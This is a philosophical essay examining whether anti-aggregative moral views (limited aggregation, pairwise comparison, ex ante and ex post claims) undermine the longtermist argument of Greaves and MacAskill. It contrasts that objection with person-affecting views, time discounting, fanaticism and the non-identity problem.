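# Anti-aggregationist ethics and the astronomical stakes of the long-term future

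## The argument from vast numbers, and the views that refuse to add up claims

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better is a central moral priority of our time. Its defenders start by pointing out that if humanity lasts even as long as a typical mammal species, most of the people who will ever live are still to come. Anti-aggregative ethics grew out of a different debate, about whether many small harms to different people can outweigh one large harm to a single person. Its proponents hold that sometimes they cannot, however many people suffer the small harms.

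Anti-aggregationist ethics bears on longtermism because longtermists often recommend projects that give each future person very little in expectation, and rely on the number of future people to make the total large. Someone who doubts that we may act on such totals has a reason to doubt these recommendations, even if she cares about future people as much as anyone does. The literature on longtermism itself is now large, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) contains some 600 pages of work by its supporters and critics.

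### The longtermist argument, step by step

The line of thought goes back at least to Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being) implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Reduced to its steps, their argument runs like this:

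1. The future may be vast. In expectation, far more people will live in the far future than are alive now.
2. Future people count equally. A benefit or a harm matters just as much if it comes in ten thousand years as it would tomorrow.
3. We can shift the course of the far future slightly, for instance by making human extinction a little less likely.
4. So effects on the far future dominate the expected value of our most important choices.

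An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The far future is, roughly, everything more than a century away.

The numbers behind step 1 vary between statements of the argument. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) reports two figures from Greaves and MacAskill, at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation and at least one quadrillion (a thousand trillion) on a more reasonable one. Greaves and MacAskill derive the quadrillion in a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assume a 1% chance that civilisation survives until Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. By 2021 they had moved to three estimates. The lowest is the 100 trillion, which corresponds to ten billion people a century for a million years and assumes no space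 settlement or conscious digital minds. The middle one is 10¹⁸. They regard the highest, 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion), as the minimum for any reasonable estimate, so both figures that Curran reports are low by their standard.

These are expected numbers, not predictions, so a small chance of a huge population can affect them more than a large chance of extinction. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the lowest estimate by about a hundred. The largest scenario that someone gives any credence to therefore tends to determine the order of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill include the smaller estimates partly for readers who distrust an argument that depends on tiny credences in the settlement of the galaxy.

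Step 2 is the moral premise that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*). This excludes time discounting, which gives a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. Distant effects can still count for less because they are harder to predict, since the probabilities already account for that uncertainty.

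Most of the empirical difficulty is in step 3. The effects of what we do now may fade with time, until after a few centuries no one could say whether they had made things better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and concede that it is true of some choices. To find exceptions, they look for persistent states, which are conditions that last an extremely long time once the world has entered them. Extinction is the obvious one, because a species that has died out is very unlikely to evolve again. Humanity's continued existence is another, on their estimate of how long we can expect to last. If something we do today changes the odds between these two states, its effect does not wash out.

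It takes only one multiplication to get from here to step 4. Take the smallest population figure, 100 trillion, and suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction in the near term by one in a billion:

10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁵

That is 100,000 expected lives from a change in risk far too small for anyone to notice. With 10²⁴ future people, the same project would be worth a quadrillion expected lives.

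As a benchmark for helping people now, Greaves and MacAskill use distributing insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions, which they take to save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The expected lives gained per $100, on the lowest and middle population estimates, are as follows.

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people |
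|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Strengthening health systems against extinction-level pandemics | 0.02 | 200 |
| Reducing the risk of catastrophe from artificial superintelligence | 100 | 1 million |

On the lowest estimate, only the last row beats the bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists here. They assume a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of that risk. They regard both figures as conservative. On the middle estimate all three rows beat the bednets, and on their main estimate they do so by a very wide margin.

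### What is best, and what we ought to do

Step 4 is a claim about value. It concerns which options have the best expected results, and nothing in it yet obliges anyone to do anything. Greaves and MacAskill accordingly separate two theses. *Axiological longtermism* is the claim that in many important choices the option with the best expected results is one of those that are best for the far future. *Deontic longtermism* is the claim that in many important choices we ought to choose one of those options. (Axiology is the theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, and deontic questions are questions about what we ought, or are permitted, to do.)

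The gap between the best option and the obligatory one hardly matters for some people. The 2019 draft follows a philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world. If axiological longtermism is true of her choice, she has reason enough to pick a longtermist project. But most people do not have that aim, and most moral theories do not require it of them. Parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers even when giving to strangers would do more good, and a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with his organs even when killing him would produce the better outcome. Showing that the best option is also obligatory therefore takes a further premise, and Greaves and MacAskill add that such duties and permissions tend to give way when enough is at stake.

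Anti-aggregative ethics bears on exactly this gap.

### Claims, and what to do with a great many of them

A person has a *claim* for or against an option when it would leave her better or worse off than some alternative would. Curran mostly calls these complaints. The more a person has at stake, the stronger her claim. A claim against dying is stronger than a claim against losing a hand, which is stronger than a claim against a headache. Claims compete when no available option satisfies all of them. Moral theories disagree about how a decision-maker should then get from the claims of separate people to a choice.

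Curran illustrates the division with a case she calls Late Train. A bystander sees a large driverless train heading towards an unconscious man on the track. She can pull a lever that brakes the train remotely. If she does, the man lives, but all N passengers arrive somewhat late. If she does not, the train kills him. Curran stipulates that however large N is, the delay has no wider consequences, such as someone missing urgent surgery or an economy collapsing.

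Suppose that being late is a millionth as bad for a passenger as dying would be for the man. On a view that permits full *aggregation*, the bystander should add up the claims on each side and favor the side with the larger total. She should pull the lever if there are a thousand passengers, but if there are two million, their claims add up to twice the man's, and she should let the train run over him.

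Nearly everyone finds this hard to accept, and Curran takes it as clear that the bystander must pull the lever for any N. *Non-aggregative* views directly imply that she must. On these views, the bystander takes up the position of each affected person in turn and compares that person's claim with each competing claim separately, without ever adding claims together. This procedure is known as pairwise comparison. The man's claim against death beats each passenger's claim against lateness, so the number of passengers makes no difference. In general, on a non-aggregative view, we should choose the option against which the strongest individual claim is weakest. The best-known example is T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, the theory that an act is right if it accords with principles that no one could reasonably reject on their own behalf.

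Numbers can still matter on such a view. If we can save either one person or five others from death, every claim is equally strong. Curran notes that several philosophers, including Scanlon, have proposed explanations of why we must save the five that don't involve adding up claims. One proposal, roughly, is that the claims balance one against one until someone on the larger side is left over, and that person's claim breaks the tie.

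Pairwise comparison is harder to accept when the larger group would suffer a harm only slightly less bad. If we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia, it favours the one, since death is worse than quadriplegia, and it would still favour the one against a thousand. Many people who are quite sure about Late Train think that here we should save the ten.

*Limited aggregation* is an attempt to keep both judgments. On this view, we may add up claims only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Weaker claims that pass this test are called *relevant*. Claims against quadriplegia are relevant to a claim against death, so we count all ten; if each is half as strong as the claim against death, three would be enough to outweigh it. Claims against lateness are not relevant to a claim against death, so we count none of them, however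 many there are. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined the approach in 2007. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, then developed and defended it as a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims.

Voorhoeve explains where the line between relevant and irrelevant claims falls by starting from the idea that each of us may, within limits, care more about our own life and well-being than about a stranger's. I am not obliged to give up my life to save yours, and probably not my legs either. But if I could save your life by enduring a sore throat, I would be wrong to refuse. Voorhoeve applies the same limits to people who compete for help. Someone who presses her claim may deprive another person of help, so she should ask whether she could justify putting her own interest first. If she stands to lose far less than the other person,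 she could not, and her claim does not count. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve also formulates the idea for decisions about health resources, proposing that we count a person's claim if and only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

Curran derives what she calls the Sacrifice Test from this. A claim against a lesser harm is relevant to another person's claim against a greater harm only if someone could permissibly refuse to suffer the lesser harm to spare the other person the greater one. A passenger who could save the man on the track by arriving late would have to do so, which means that a claim against lateness fails the test. But someone who could save a stranger's life only by becoming quadriplegic may surely refuse, so a claim against quadriplegia passes. The test gives only a necessary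 condition for relevance, so it does not settle every case, but it lets us argue about relevance without relying only on intuitions about the numbers.

Denying that the passengers' claims add up could mean either of two things. The axiological thesis is that small harms never sum to something worse than a large one, so a world in which a trillion people are late is no worse than one in which a man dies under a train. The deontic thesis, which concerns what we may do, is that the sum may well be worse, but the bystander still may not act on it. Curran defends the deontic thesis and sets the axiological one aside, partly because she finds it implausible. The terms "non-aggregative" and "limited aggregation" describe deontic views.

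Greaves and MacAskill also think that the deontic reading is more plausible, because anti-aggregative views can give cyclic verdicts. Suppose that claims against a broken wrist are relevant to a claim against paralysis, and claims against paralysis are relevant to a claim against death, but claims against a broken wrist are not relevant to a claim against death. Then, for large enough groups, we should prevent many paralyses rather than one death, and very many broken wrists rather than those paralyses, but the one death rather than the broken wrists. Most philosophers doubt that "better than" can be cyclic, but quite a few are prepared to accept that "ought to choose rather than" can be.

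On the deontic reading, someone can accept all four steps of the longtermist argument, the multiplication, and the axiological longtermism that follows from it, and still deny that she ought to act accordingly.

The usual reason for refusing to add claims together is that no one suffers the total. The passengers lose two million hours between them, but each person loses only one. Curran, following Robert Nozick, says that weighing one enormous combined claim against the man's means speaking for a person who does not exist.

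### Whose claim, when the outcome is uncertain

The bystander in Late Train knows who will die and who will be late. The outcomes of longtermist projects are uncertain, and there are two ways to work out what claims people have under risk.

An *ex ante* claim belongs to a particular person, and its strength depends on how much an option changes her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An *ex post* claim belongs to whoever would turn out to be harmed or helped, and it is weighted by how much the option changes the chance of that outcome. Curran distinguishes the two by how we pick people out. Ex ante, we use something like a name, which refers to the same person whatever happens. Ex post, we use a description such as "the person who would die without treatment", which fits different people in different outcomes.

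Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, illustrates this with a case she adapts from Norman Daniels and calls Dose Distribution. Someone has to decide who gets the only five doses of a drug for a fatal disease. Bernard is already ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five doses, in which case he will almost certainly recover. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and we do not know which. Giving them one dose each as a vaccine would protect all five.

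Ex ante, Bernard has a claim against near-certain death, while Caspar and the other four each have a claim against a one-in-five risk of death. Bernard's claim is about five times as strong as any other individual's, so he gets the medicine. Ex post, one of the five will certainly die without the vaccine, and that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's, so the two options tie. The choice between ex ante and ex post matters here because claims are compared individually. If they were added up, there would be about one expected death on each side either way.

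The gap between the ex ante and ex post views grows without limit as the group gets larger. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill compare saving Alice for certain with holding a lottery to decide which one of a million other people to save. Ex post, the two options are equally good, since one person lives either way. Ex ante, each of the million has a claim only one-millionth as strong as Alice's.

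Two variants of Dose Distribution show how *probability-weighting*, reducing the strength of a claim because the harm or benefit is unlikely, applies to ex post claims. In one, there is a 60% chance that exactly one of the five will fall ill and a 40% chance that none will. The ex post claim for the vaccine is then a claim against death at 60% of full strength, and Bernard's is stronger. In the other variant, each of the five faces an independent one-in-five risk. Up to five people might die, so there are five ex post claims, weighted by the chance that at least one person would die, that at least two would, and so on. The weights are roughly 67%, 26%, 6%, 0.7% and 0.03%. They sum to one, the expected number of deaths, but on a non-aggregative view that sum is irrelevant, and Bernard's claim competes only with the strongest single claim on the other side, at 67%.

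Curran argues that we should weight ex post claims by their probability, because otherwise we could hardly do anything. This may seem odd, since an unlikely death is no less bad for the person who dies. But she imagines a new flight path with a small chance that a plane will crash on an island and kill one of the inhabitants. Without the weighting, the claim of the islander who would die outweighs every passenger's claim to a convenient journey, and no one could fly.

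Non-aggregative and limited-aggregation views therefore each have an ex ante and an ex post form, so there are four anti-aggregative positions someone might take on choices between people alive now and people in the far future.

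## How the aggregation objection differs from person-affecting and time-discounting objections

Someone may prefer to spend money on people alive today rather than on the far future for several reasons. She may think that many small claims do not add up to outweigh a large one, that creating happy people benefits no one, that later benefits count for less, or that we should not let very small probabilities drive our choices. People often confuse these four objections because they count against much the same projects. But they deny different steps of the longtermist argument, so a reply that defeats one can fail to answer the other three.

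Time discounting is the easiest to place, since it contradicts the premise that a benefit or harm matters equally whenever it occurs.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone. Someone who holds this view can agree that people in the year 12,000 matter as much as we do, if there will be such people. But she rejects counting every person who never comes to exist as a life lost, as longtermists do when they multiply a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk by 100 trillion future people. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy ..." Thomas (2019), in a talk on *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the appeal of this attitude in terms of victims. If we create someone whose life is bad, she has a complaint about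 what we did, but if we decline to create someone whose life would have been good, no one exists to complain.

The objection from *fanaticism* is about expected value. A decision rule is fanatical if it prefers a chance of a large enough benefit to a certain benefit, however small the chance and however large the certain benefit. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

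On the deontic reading, the aggregation objection challenges only the inference that we ought to choose an option because it is best.

### Four cases

Real longtermist projects usually invite several of these objections at once, so it helps to have artificial cases that keep them apart.

In Late Train, two million passengers will be late unless a bystander lets one man die. In Buried Waste, we can save ten people today or seal a store of toxic waste that will otherwise kill a thousand people in 500 years. Those thousand people will exist whatever we do. In New Colony, we can save one person's life or found a settlement next year where a million people will live happily, none of whom would otherwise exist. In Long Shot, a trillion people already live across the galaxy and a disaster is about to kill them all. We can save one other person for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving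 the trillion.

| Case | Claims may not be summed | Creating people benefits no one | Later benefits count less | Tiny probabilities should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Train | Applies: a delay is trivial next to a death | No: everyone already exists | No: it all happens today | No: the outcomes are certain |
| Buried Waste | No: deaths compete with deaths | No: the victims will exist anyway | Applies: the thousand die 500 years later | No: the deaths are certain |
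| New Colony | Depends on whether possible people have claims | Applies: no one is worse off if we never found it | Barely: it starts next year | No: success is certain |
| Long Shot | Applies if a tiny chance gives only a tiny claim | No: everyone already exists | No: the disaster is imminent | Applies: the odds are one in a billion |

The Buried Waste row may surprise people who associate anti-aggregative views with short-termism. Every claim in this case is a claim against death, so a limited aggregationist adds up the claims of the thousand and favours them over the ten. A non-aggregationist who balances equal claims one against one also favours the thousand, because 990 claims on the side of the future remain after the claims of the ten are balanced.

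The case depends on the stipulation that the same thousand people will exist either way. Almost anything we do now will, after a few generations, affect who meets whom and which children they have. Acts that change who comes to exist seem to harm none of the people who later have lives worth living, because those people would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. If sealing the waste also changed who was alive in 500 years, the person-affecting objection might apply.

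Long Shot is the hardest case to interpret because two objections apply to it. Trying to save the trillion saves a thousand lives in expectation, while the alternative saves one. Someone who still prefers to save the one might distrust the odds, or she might think that nobody among the trillion has a claim nearly as strong as that one person's.

### What a 1% discount rate does

Economists call the rate of time discounting the rate of pure time preference. At an annual rate r, a benefit t years away has 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the weight it would have today. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years away therefore counts for

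1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/21,000

of a life today. In Buried Waste the delay is 500 years, which reduces each death to about 1/145 of a present one. The thousand deaths then weigh as much as seven today, and we should save the ten.

Discounting future lives at 1% a year is enough on its own to undermine the longtermist calculation. Suppose Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 100 trillion future people is spread evenly over the next million years. Together, those people would then count for about as much as ten billion people today, with more than 99% of that weight falling within the first 500 years. Discounting reduces the value of a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk from 100,000 expected lives to ten. Adding another million years at the end would make no noticeable difference.

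Discounting future welfare also has implausible implications in other cases. Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think we should clearly save the two. But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the two count for only about 0.8 of the one, so discounting implies that we should save the one. At the same rate, someone in the year 1026 should have let 20,000 of us die to save a single neighbour. Thomas describes discounting the welfare of future generations as popular among economists and pretty unpopular among philosophers, and cases like these are a large part of why philosophers dislike it.

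Greaves and colleagues accept that a pound now is better than a pound in ten years, because we expect to be richer by then and an extra pound benefits a richer person less. This is not a reason to discount future pain, which is just as hard to bear when it comes later.

An anti-aggregationist can object to longtermism without discounting the future. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) assumes temporal neutrality throughout, and notes that rejecting it would be a different and more fundamental objection to Greaves and MacAskill.

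### Refusing to sum without favouring the present

Heikkinen's main example spans hundreds of years, but the argument doesn't depend on time. Lisa has a million dollars from a will, which she must spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can either pay for a treatment that saves one person's life or set up a foundation that will run for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. On any anti-aggregative view, she should save the one person, as in Late Train. On a fully aggregative view, she should set up the foundation, assuming that a million minor ailments add up to more than one death.

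If the million patients all lived this year instead, neither verdict would change. This version is a quick way to check whether someone is making the aggregation objection, since a person who discounted future benefits would find the foundation much more attractive here.

Heikkinen also says the problem is not about person-affecting views. An ethicist may regard future people as our equals, think it is very good for happy people to come into existence, believe that human extinction would be the worst event in history, and still tell Lisa to save the one patient.

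Together, the objections sometimes support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Suppose that the buried waste will kill a million people rather than a thousand. At 1% a year, someone who discounts and sums will count these deaths as about 6,900 present ones, and will give up the ten people today to prevent them. A limited aggregationist who doesn't discount will also give up the ten. But for someone who accepts both discounting and limited aggregation, discounting reduces each later claim against death to 1/145 of its strength, and she may decide that this is too weak to be relevant to a present person's claim against death. She would then let any number of people die in 500 years to save one person now.

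### What the procreation asymmetry implies for the long term

The opposite combination, a person-affecting view with unrestricted summing, has a detailed defence. The procreation asymmetry is the view that, if no one else is affected, we ought not to create people who would have bad lives, and may, but need not, create people who would have good ones. It seems to remove most of the case for longtermism. Thomas, in the working paper behind the talk, contrasts a Good Future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives with an Extinct Future of none. If we ought to maximise expected total welfare, a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the Good Future instead of the Extinct Future would justify destroying all the well-being of the eight billion people now alive, ten times over. On the asymmetry, we may choose the Extinct Future if these are the only two options.

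But the asymmetry alone gives no guidance when we are unsure what our acts will lead to. Thomas extends it to such cases and arrives at four theories that differ on two questions. One is whether creating good lives can justify making people who exist anyway worse off. On *soft* theories it can, though it never requires us to do so, and on *hard* theories it can't. The other is whether, when choosing between creating some people with good lives and creating different people with better ones, we must create the better-off people. On *wide* theories we must, and on *narrow* theories we need not.

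(Thornley uses "person-affecting" for any view on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives, all else being equal. This covers Thomas's wide theories, although they can condemn a choice that is worse for no one.)

Thomas then applies the theories to a choice between three policies. Under the status quo, a great future is very likely, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future, in which as many people live as in the great future but their lives are on average barely worth living. The other two policies make present people worse off by the same amount. One replaces the possible extinction with a great future, and the other replaces the possible drab future with a great one.

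| Theory | Keep the status quo | Remove the extinction risk | Remove the risk of a drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

As one would expect, none of the theories requires us to reduce the risk of extinction. But all four imply that doing nothing is wrong, and the hard theories require present people to make sacrifices specifically to prevent the drab future. Thomas found it particularly surprising that even the narrow, soft theory, the most permissive, rules out the status quo.

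The result depends on Thomas's stipulation that the drab future contains some bad lives, whose badness in expectation exceeds the loss to people now. He also mentions, and tentatively rejects, a variant of the narrow, hard theory on which the good lives in the drab future make up for the bad ones. That variant requires us to keep the status quo. Thomas's published version of *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* (2022) contains only two theories, which differ over the non-identity problem, and argues that creating good lives can justify doing harm.

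The assumption is easy to satisfy if we add up harms across lives. If only one in a million of the 10²⁰ lives in a drab future were bad, there would be 100 trillion bad lives, or about 12,500 for each person alive today. Even if the drab future had a probability of only one in a thousand, the expected number of bad lives would be more than ten for each person alive today. Thomas's theories freely add up expected welfare across people who will exist whatever we do, and they add up the badness of bad lives in the same way. An anti-aggregationist can't argue like this. She would have to compare how bad the worst of those lives would be, and how likely, with the largest sacrifice we demand of anyone now. So here a person-affecting view agrees with longtermism by using the kind of aggregation that anti-aggregationists reject.

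Greaves and colleagues reach a similar conclusion less formally. They grant that extinction might not be so bad on a person-affecting view, but point out that we can affect other lasting conditions too. Advanced AI systems with bad values could control human affairs indefinitely, and climate change could slow growth and leave later generations permanently worse off.

Thornley thinks we should reject person-affecting views altogether. Suppose we can create Amy with a barely good life at welfare level 1, or Bobby with a wonderful life at level 100. On narrow views, either choice is permissible. Now suppose we can also create both at level 10. If we may still create Amy alone at level 1, we may make her worse off than she could have been merely to avoid creating someone else with a good life. If we may create both at level 10, we may cut Bobby's welfare by nine-tenths to add a mediocre life.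 If we may only create Bobby alone, creating Amy alone has become wrong just because we gained an option that it would be wrong to take. Wide views avoid this trilemma, but Thornley argues that on these views it can matter whether we carry out a choice by pulling one lever or two.

He concludes that, all else being equal, we are required to create people with good lives. An anti-aggregationist can accept this without changing her view, because her objection applies only when someone has a competing claim, and in that case all else is not equal.

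### Fanaticism and the spread of benefits

The Pascal's mugging thought experiment shows why fanaticism worries people. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and says that, if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a vast number of people. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If your credence that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, he only has to threaten a quintillion people (a thousand quadrillion) for the expected loss to reach a thousand lives. If you become more sceptical, he can name a bigger number. Someone who maximises expected value therefore seems obliged to hand over the wallet.

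*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) finds that on some plausible views of the world, the expected advantage of longtermist projects depends heavily on probabilities of this "Pascalian" kind. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that longtermists need not rely on them, because there might be a 5% or 10% chance, which is not tiny, that something, perhaps space settlement, secures humanity's survival for the very long term.

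This helps with only one of the two probabilities. The chance that the future is vast may be 5%, but a donor also has to consider the chance that her money makes the difference. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. At that rate, a gift of £10,000 reduces it by one in ten billion. A donor who judges her gift by itself may well be making a Pascalian gamble, though a government that spends the whole billion is not obviously making one.

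Heikkinen's (2022) thesis, *Evaluating strong longtermism*, has separate chapters on aggregation, the procreation asymmetry and fanaticism. Heikkinen recommends that longtermists avoid fanaticism by "tail discounting", which roughly means ignoring the best and worst extremes of what might happen when they are improbable enough. This is unrelated to time discounting. It would resolve the mugger case but make no difference to Lisa's, since neither of her options depends on an improbable outcome.

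In the earlier paper, however, Heikkinen suggests that the two problems may overlap. In its example, Sarah wants to do as much good as she can with a million dollars. She can give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers to extremely poor families, and significantly benefit about a thousand households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, for a very small chance of significantly improving an enormous number of future lives. Many people are uneasy about the second option even if its expected value is higher. Effective altruists have tended to treat this unease as a general problem for decision theory, but Heikkinen proposes that at least part of it may belong to moral philosophy instead. Perhaps we are uneasy because each poor family has a strong claim to a benefit that is certain, while each future person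 has only a minute chance of gaining anything.

The unease remains even when only one person is affected, which suggests that that isn't the whole explanation. Suppose that Anna can expect another fifty good years. Her doctor can give her a drug that has a one-in-a-billion chance of extending her life to 100 trillion good years, but will otherwise kill her at once. The drug offers 100,000 expected years, 2,000 times as many as she has without it. Hardly anyone would take it, and we would be appalled if the doctor gave it to her because of this calculation. Yet no one else has a claim that competes with hers, and if we measure her claims by her expected well-being, her claim to the drug is stronger than her claim to the fifty years.

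The trillionth year of a life may be worth less to Anna than the first, but that is a claim about well-being and has nothing to do with how we spread benefits over different people. So at least some of our resistance to long shots has a source that anti-aggregative ethics does not explain.

We can isolate the part that Heikkinen's suggestion might explain by changing only who gets the prize. Anna again loses fifty years of life, but the one-in-a-billion chance is now a chance of giving fifty more years to each of two trillion other people. The expected number of years is the same as before. But Anna would now lose her life for people none of whom has more than a billionth of her claim, and she could fairly complain about that, as she could not if the prize were her own. If this gamble seems worse than the drug, Heikkinen's suggestion accounts for the difference.

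## Whether future and merely possible people have claims

Anna and the two trillion people who might gain from her gamble already exist, but most of the people in the longtermist calculation do not. Whether these people have claims depends partly on how our choices affect their existence.

Some people, such as a child who is five today and will be 79 in 2100, will exist whatever we choose. Often, though, we can be sure that there will be people but not who they will be. Someone will presumably be living in 2400 whether or not we burn our remaining coal, but different people will be living then if we burn it. Other people, like the million settlers in New Colony, are extra. If we never establish the colony, they will not exist, and nobody will exist in their place.

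A contractualist asks whether each future or merely possible person could reasonably reject a principle that permits what we are about to do.

### People who will exist whatever we do

Theories that treat morality as a bargain for mutual advantage struggle to explain what we owe people born long after us, who can do nothing for us in return. Scanlon's theory avoids this problem because it starts from our wish to justify ourselves to others, who need not be alive yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out that someone planning a power plant that will leak radiation in the future can still ask whether the victims might reasonably object. The thousand people in Buried Waste therefore have claims against death just as we do.

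But the existence of nearly everyone in the far future depends on what we do. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, and a slightly different moment of conception would almost certainly have produced someone else. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives the example of crossing a street and making a stranger pause, which can be enough to change who is born. A policy that matters many centuries from now will change the identity of everyone who lives then, including nearly all of the 100 trillion people in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate.

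### Depletion

Derek Parfit, who made the non-identity problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a community that must either conserve or deplete its resources. In Martin's (2024) description of the case in *Navigating Nonidentity*, Depletion makes life slightly better than Conservation would for two centuries, and then much worse for many centuries. Even then, everyone's life is worth living.

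Intuitively, the community ought to conserve. But suppose life eventually falls to level 40 under Depletion, when it would have been at 90 under Conservation. By then the two policies have produced entirely different populations. A woman living at 40 under Depletion cannot say that Conservation would have given her 90, because she would never have been born. The people who would have lived at 90 do not exist, so they cannot object either. In *Persons in Prospect*, our descendants who "commute on foot or read by candlelight" have to acknowledge that we could not have conserved anything for them.

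A total utilitarian can point out that 90 is more than 40. This answer is unavailable to anyone who thinks that a person has a claim only if another option would have been better for her. On this view, the people in the depleted world have no claims, so the problem would remain even if we added up everyone's claims without limit. It is therefore not confined to non-aggregative views.

Scanlon cannot give the utilitarian's answer, because his theory contains what Parfit called the *impersonalist restriction*. We may reject a principle only for reasons we have on our own behalf, and not because it makes the world worse. In an example of Scanlon's that Martin repeats, someone wants to turn the Grand Canyon into a theme park. I can object that I will no longer be able to enjoy it, but not that the canyon is valuable in itself. Its value may be an excellent reason to leave it alone, but that reason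 isn't part of what we owe to each other.

The same difficulty arises within a single family. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Parfit, Mary can have a child in winter or in summer. A child born in winter would have serious ailments but a life worth living. Waiting until summer would be mildly inconvenient for Mary, but she would have a different, healthy child. She has the winter child. She seems to have acted wrongly, but her son has nothing to gain from a principle that would have required her to wait.

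### What future people might complain about

Scanlon says he has no worked-out view of the matter, but he suggests that the objections that count are reasons "any individual would have in virtue of being in a certain position". Rahul Kumar has developed this thought since *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). Moral principles, like laws, refer to types of people in types of situations. We can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is, and a particular employee can then complain that she did not get what we owe to anyone in her position.

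Kumar thinks about future people in the same way. We owe some consideration to whoever will be living several centuries from now. If we deplete the resources, we fail to give that consideration, and the people later born occupy the standpoint we disregarded. So we have wronged them, even though we have not made them worse off.

An act can wrong someone without making her worse off. A reckless driver wrongs the pedestrian he narrowly misses. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to let a man board because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but he can still complain about it. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue similarly that whether someone is better off existing does not settle whether we wronged her. But the driver could have driven carefully past the same pedestrian, and the airline could have treated the same man fairly. In Depletion, no option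 lets the woman at level 40 both exist and get what Kumar says we owe her.

Martin thinks this is fatal. If the objection to Depletion belongs to the standpoint itself, contractualism becomes a theory of what we owe to types of people, and we cannot justify ourselves to a type. If it belongs to the woman at level 40, she objects that Depletion is worse for people of her type while conceding that it is not worse for her. Martin argues that this is not a reason she has on her own behalf, so it violates the impersonalist restriction.

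To show why this matters, Martin imagines two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but is more expensive, and for medical reasons no patient is eligible for both. Suppose we choose B. If the relevant standpoint is "future patient", those who receive B can complain that future patients would have done better under A. But this general description leaves out the most important fact about them, which is that they would have received no treatment under A.

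The case would be different if we did not know which patients could have which treatment. We would then have to justify our choice to particular sick people who, for all we know, might end up in either programme, and thinking about "a future patient" would be a good way to do so. Kumar does combine his view with an ex ante approach to risk, but Martin replies that this cannot help in Depletion, because there is no one who might, for all we know, end up in either world.

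Kumar might point out that the patients lose a treatment if we choose A, whereas someone who never exists loses nothing. The description "future person" may therefore not hide an interest the way "future patient" does. But Martin's main objection still stands, because the complaint is still not the woman's own. Anyone who accepts Kumar's view has to relax the impersonalist restriction, and then needs a new explanation of why the value of the Grand Canyon doesn't count.

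Caspar Hare's *Voices from another world* (2007) offers another way to care about future people, based on the difference between names and descriptions. If a very tall woman walks into a room, the tallest person in the room may be taller than before, although nobody has grown. Similarly, if Mary waits until summer to conceive, "her child" will be healthier, although no child becomes healthier. Philosophers call concern for whoever fits a description *de dicto*, and concern for a particular individual *de re*. In the *de dicto* sense, Conservation is better for the people of 2400, whoever they are.

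Nobody seems to have a complaint about Mary's decision not to wait before having a child. Martin notes that Hare, unlike Kumar, does not assume that Mary has wronged the particular child she gives birth to. Her son can agree that she ought to have waited without holding anything against her. This may be a good account of what Mary should have cared about, but it does not by itself settle whose claims an anti-aggregationist should compare.

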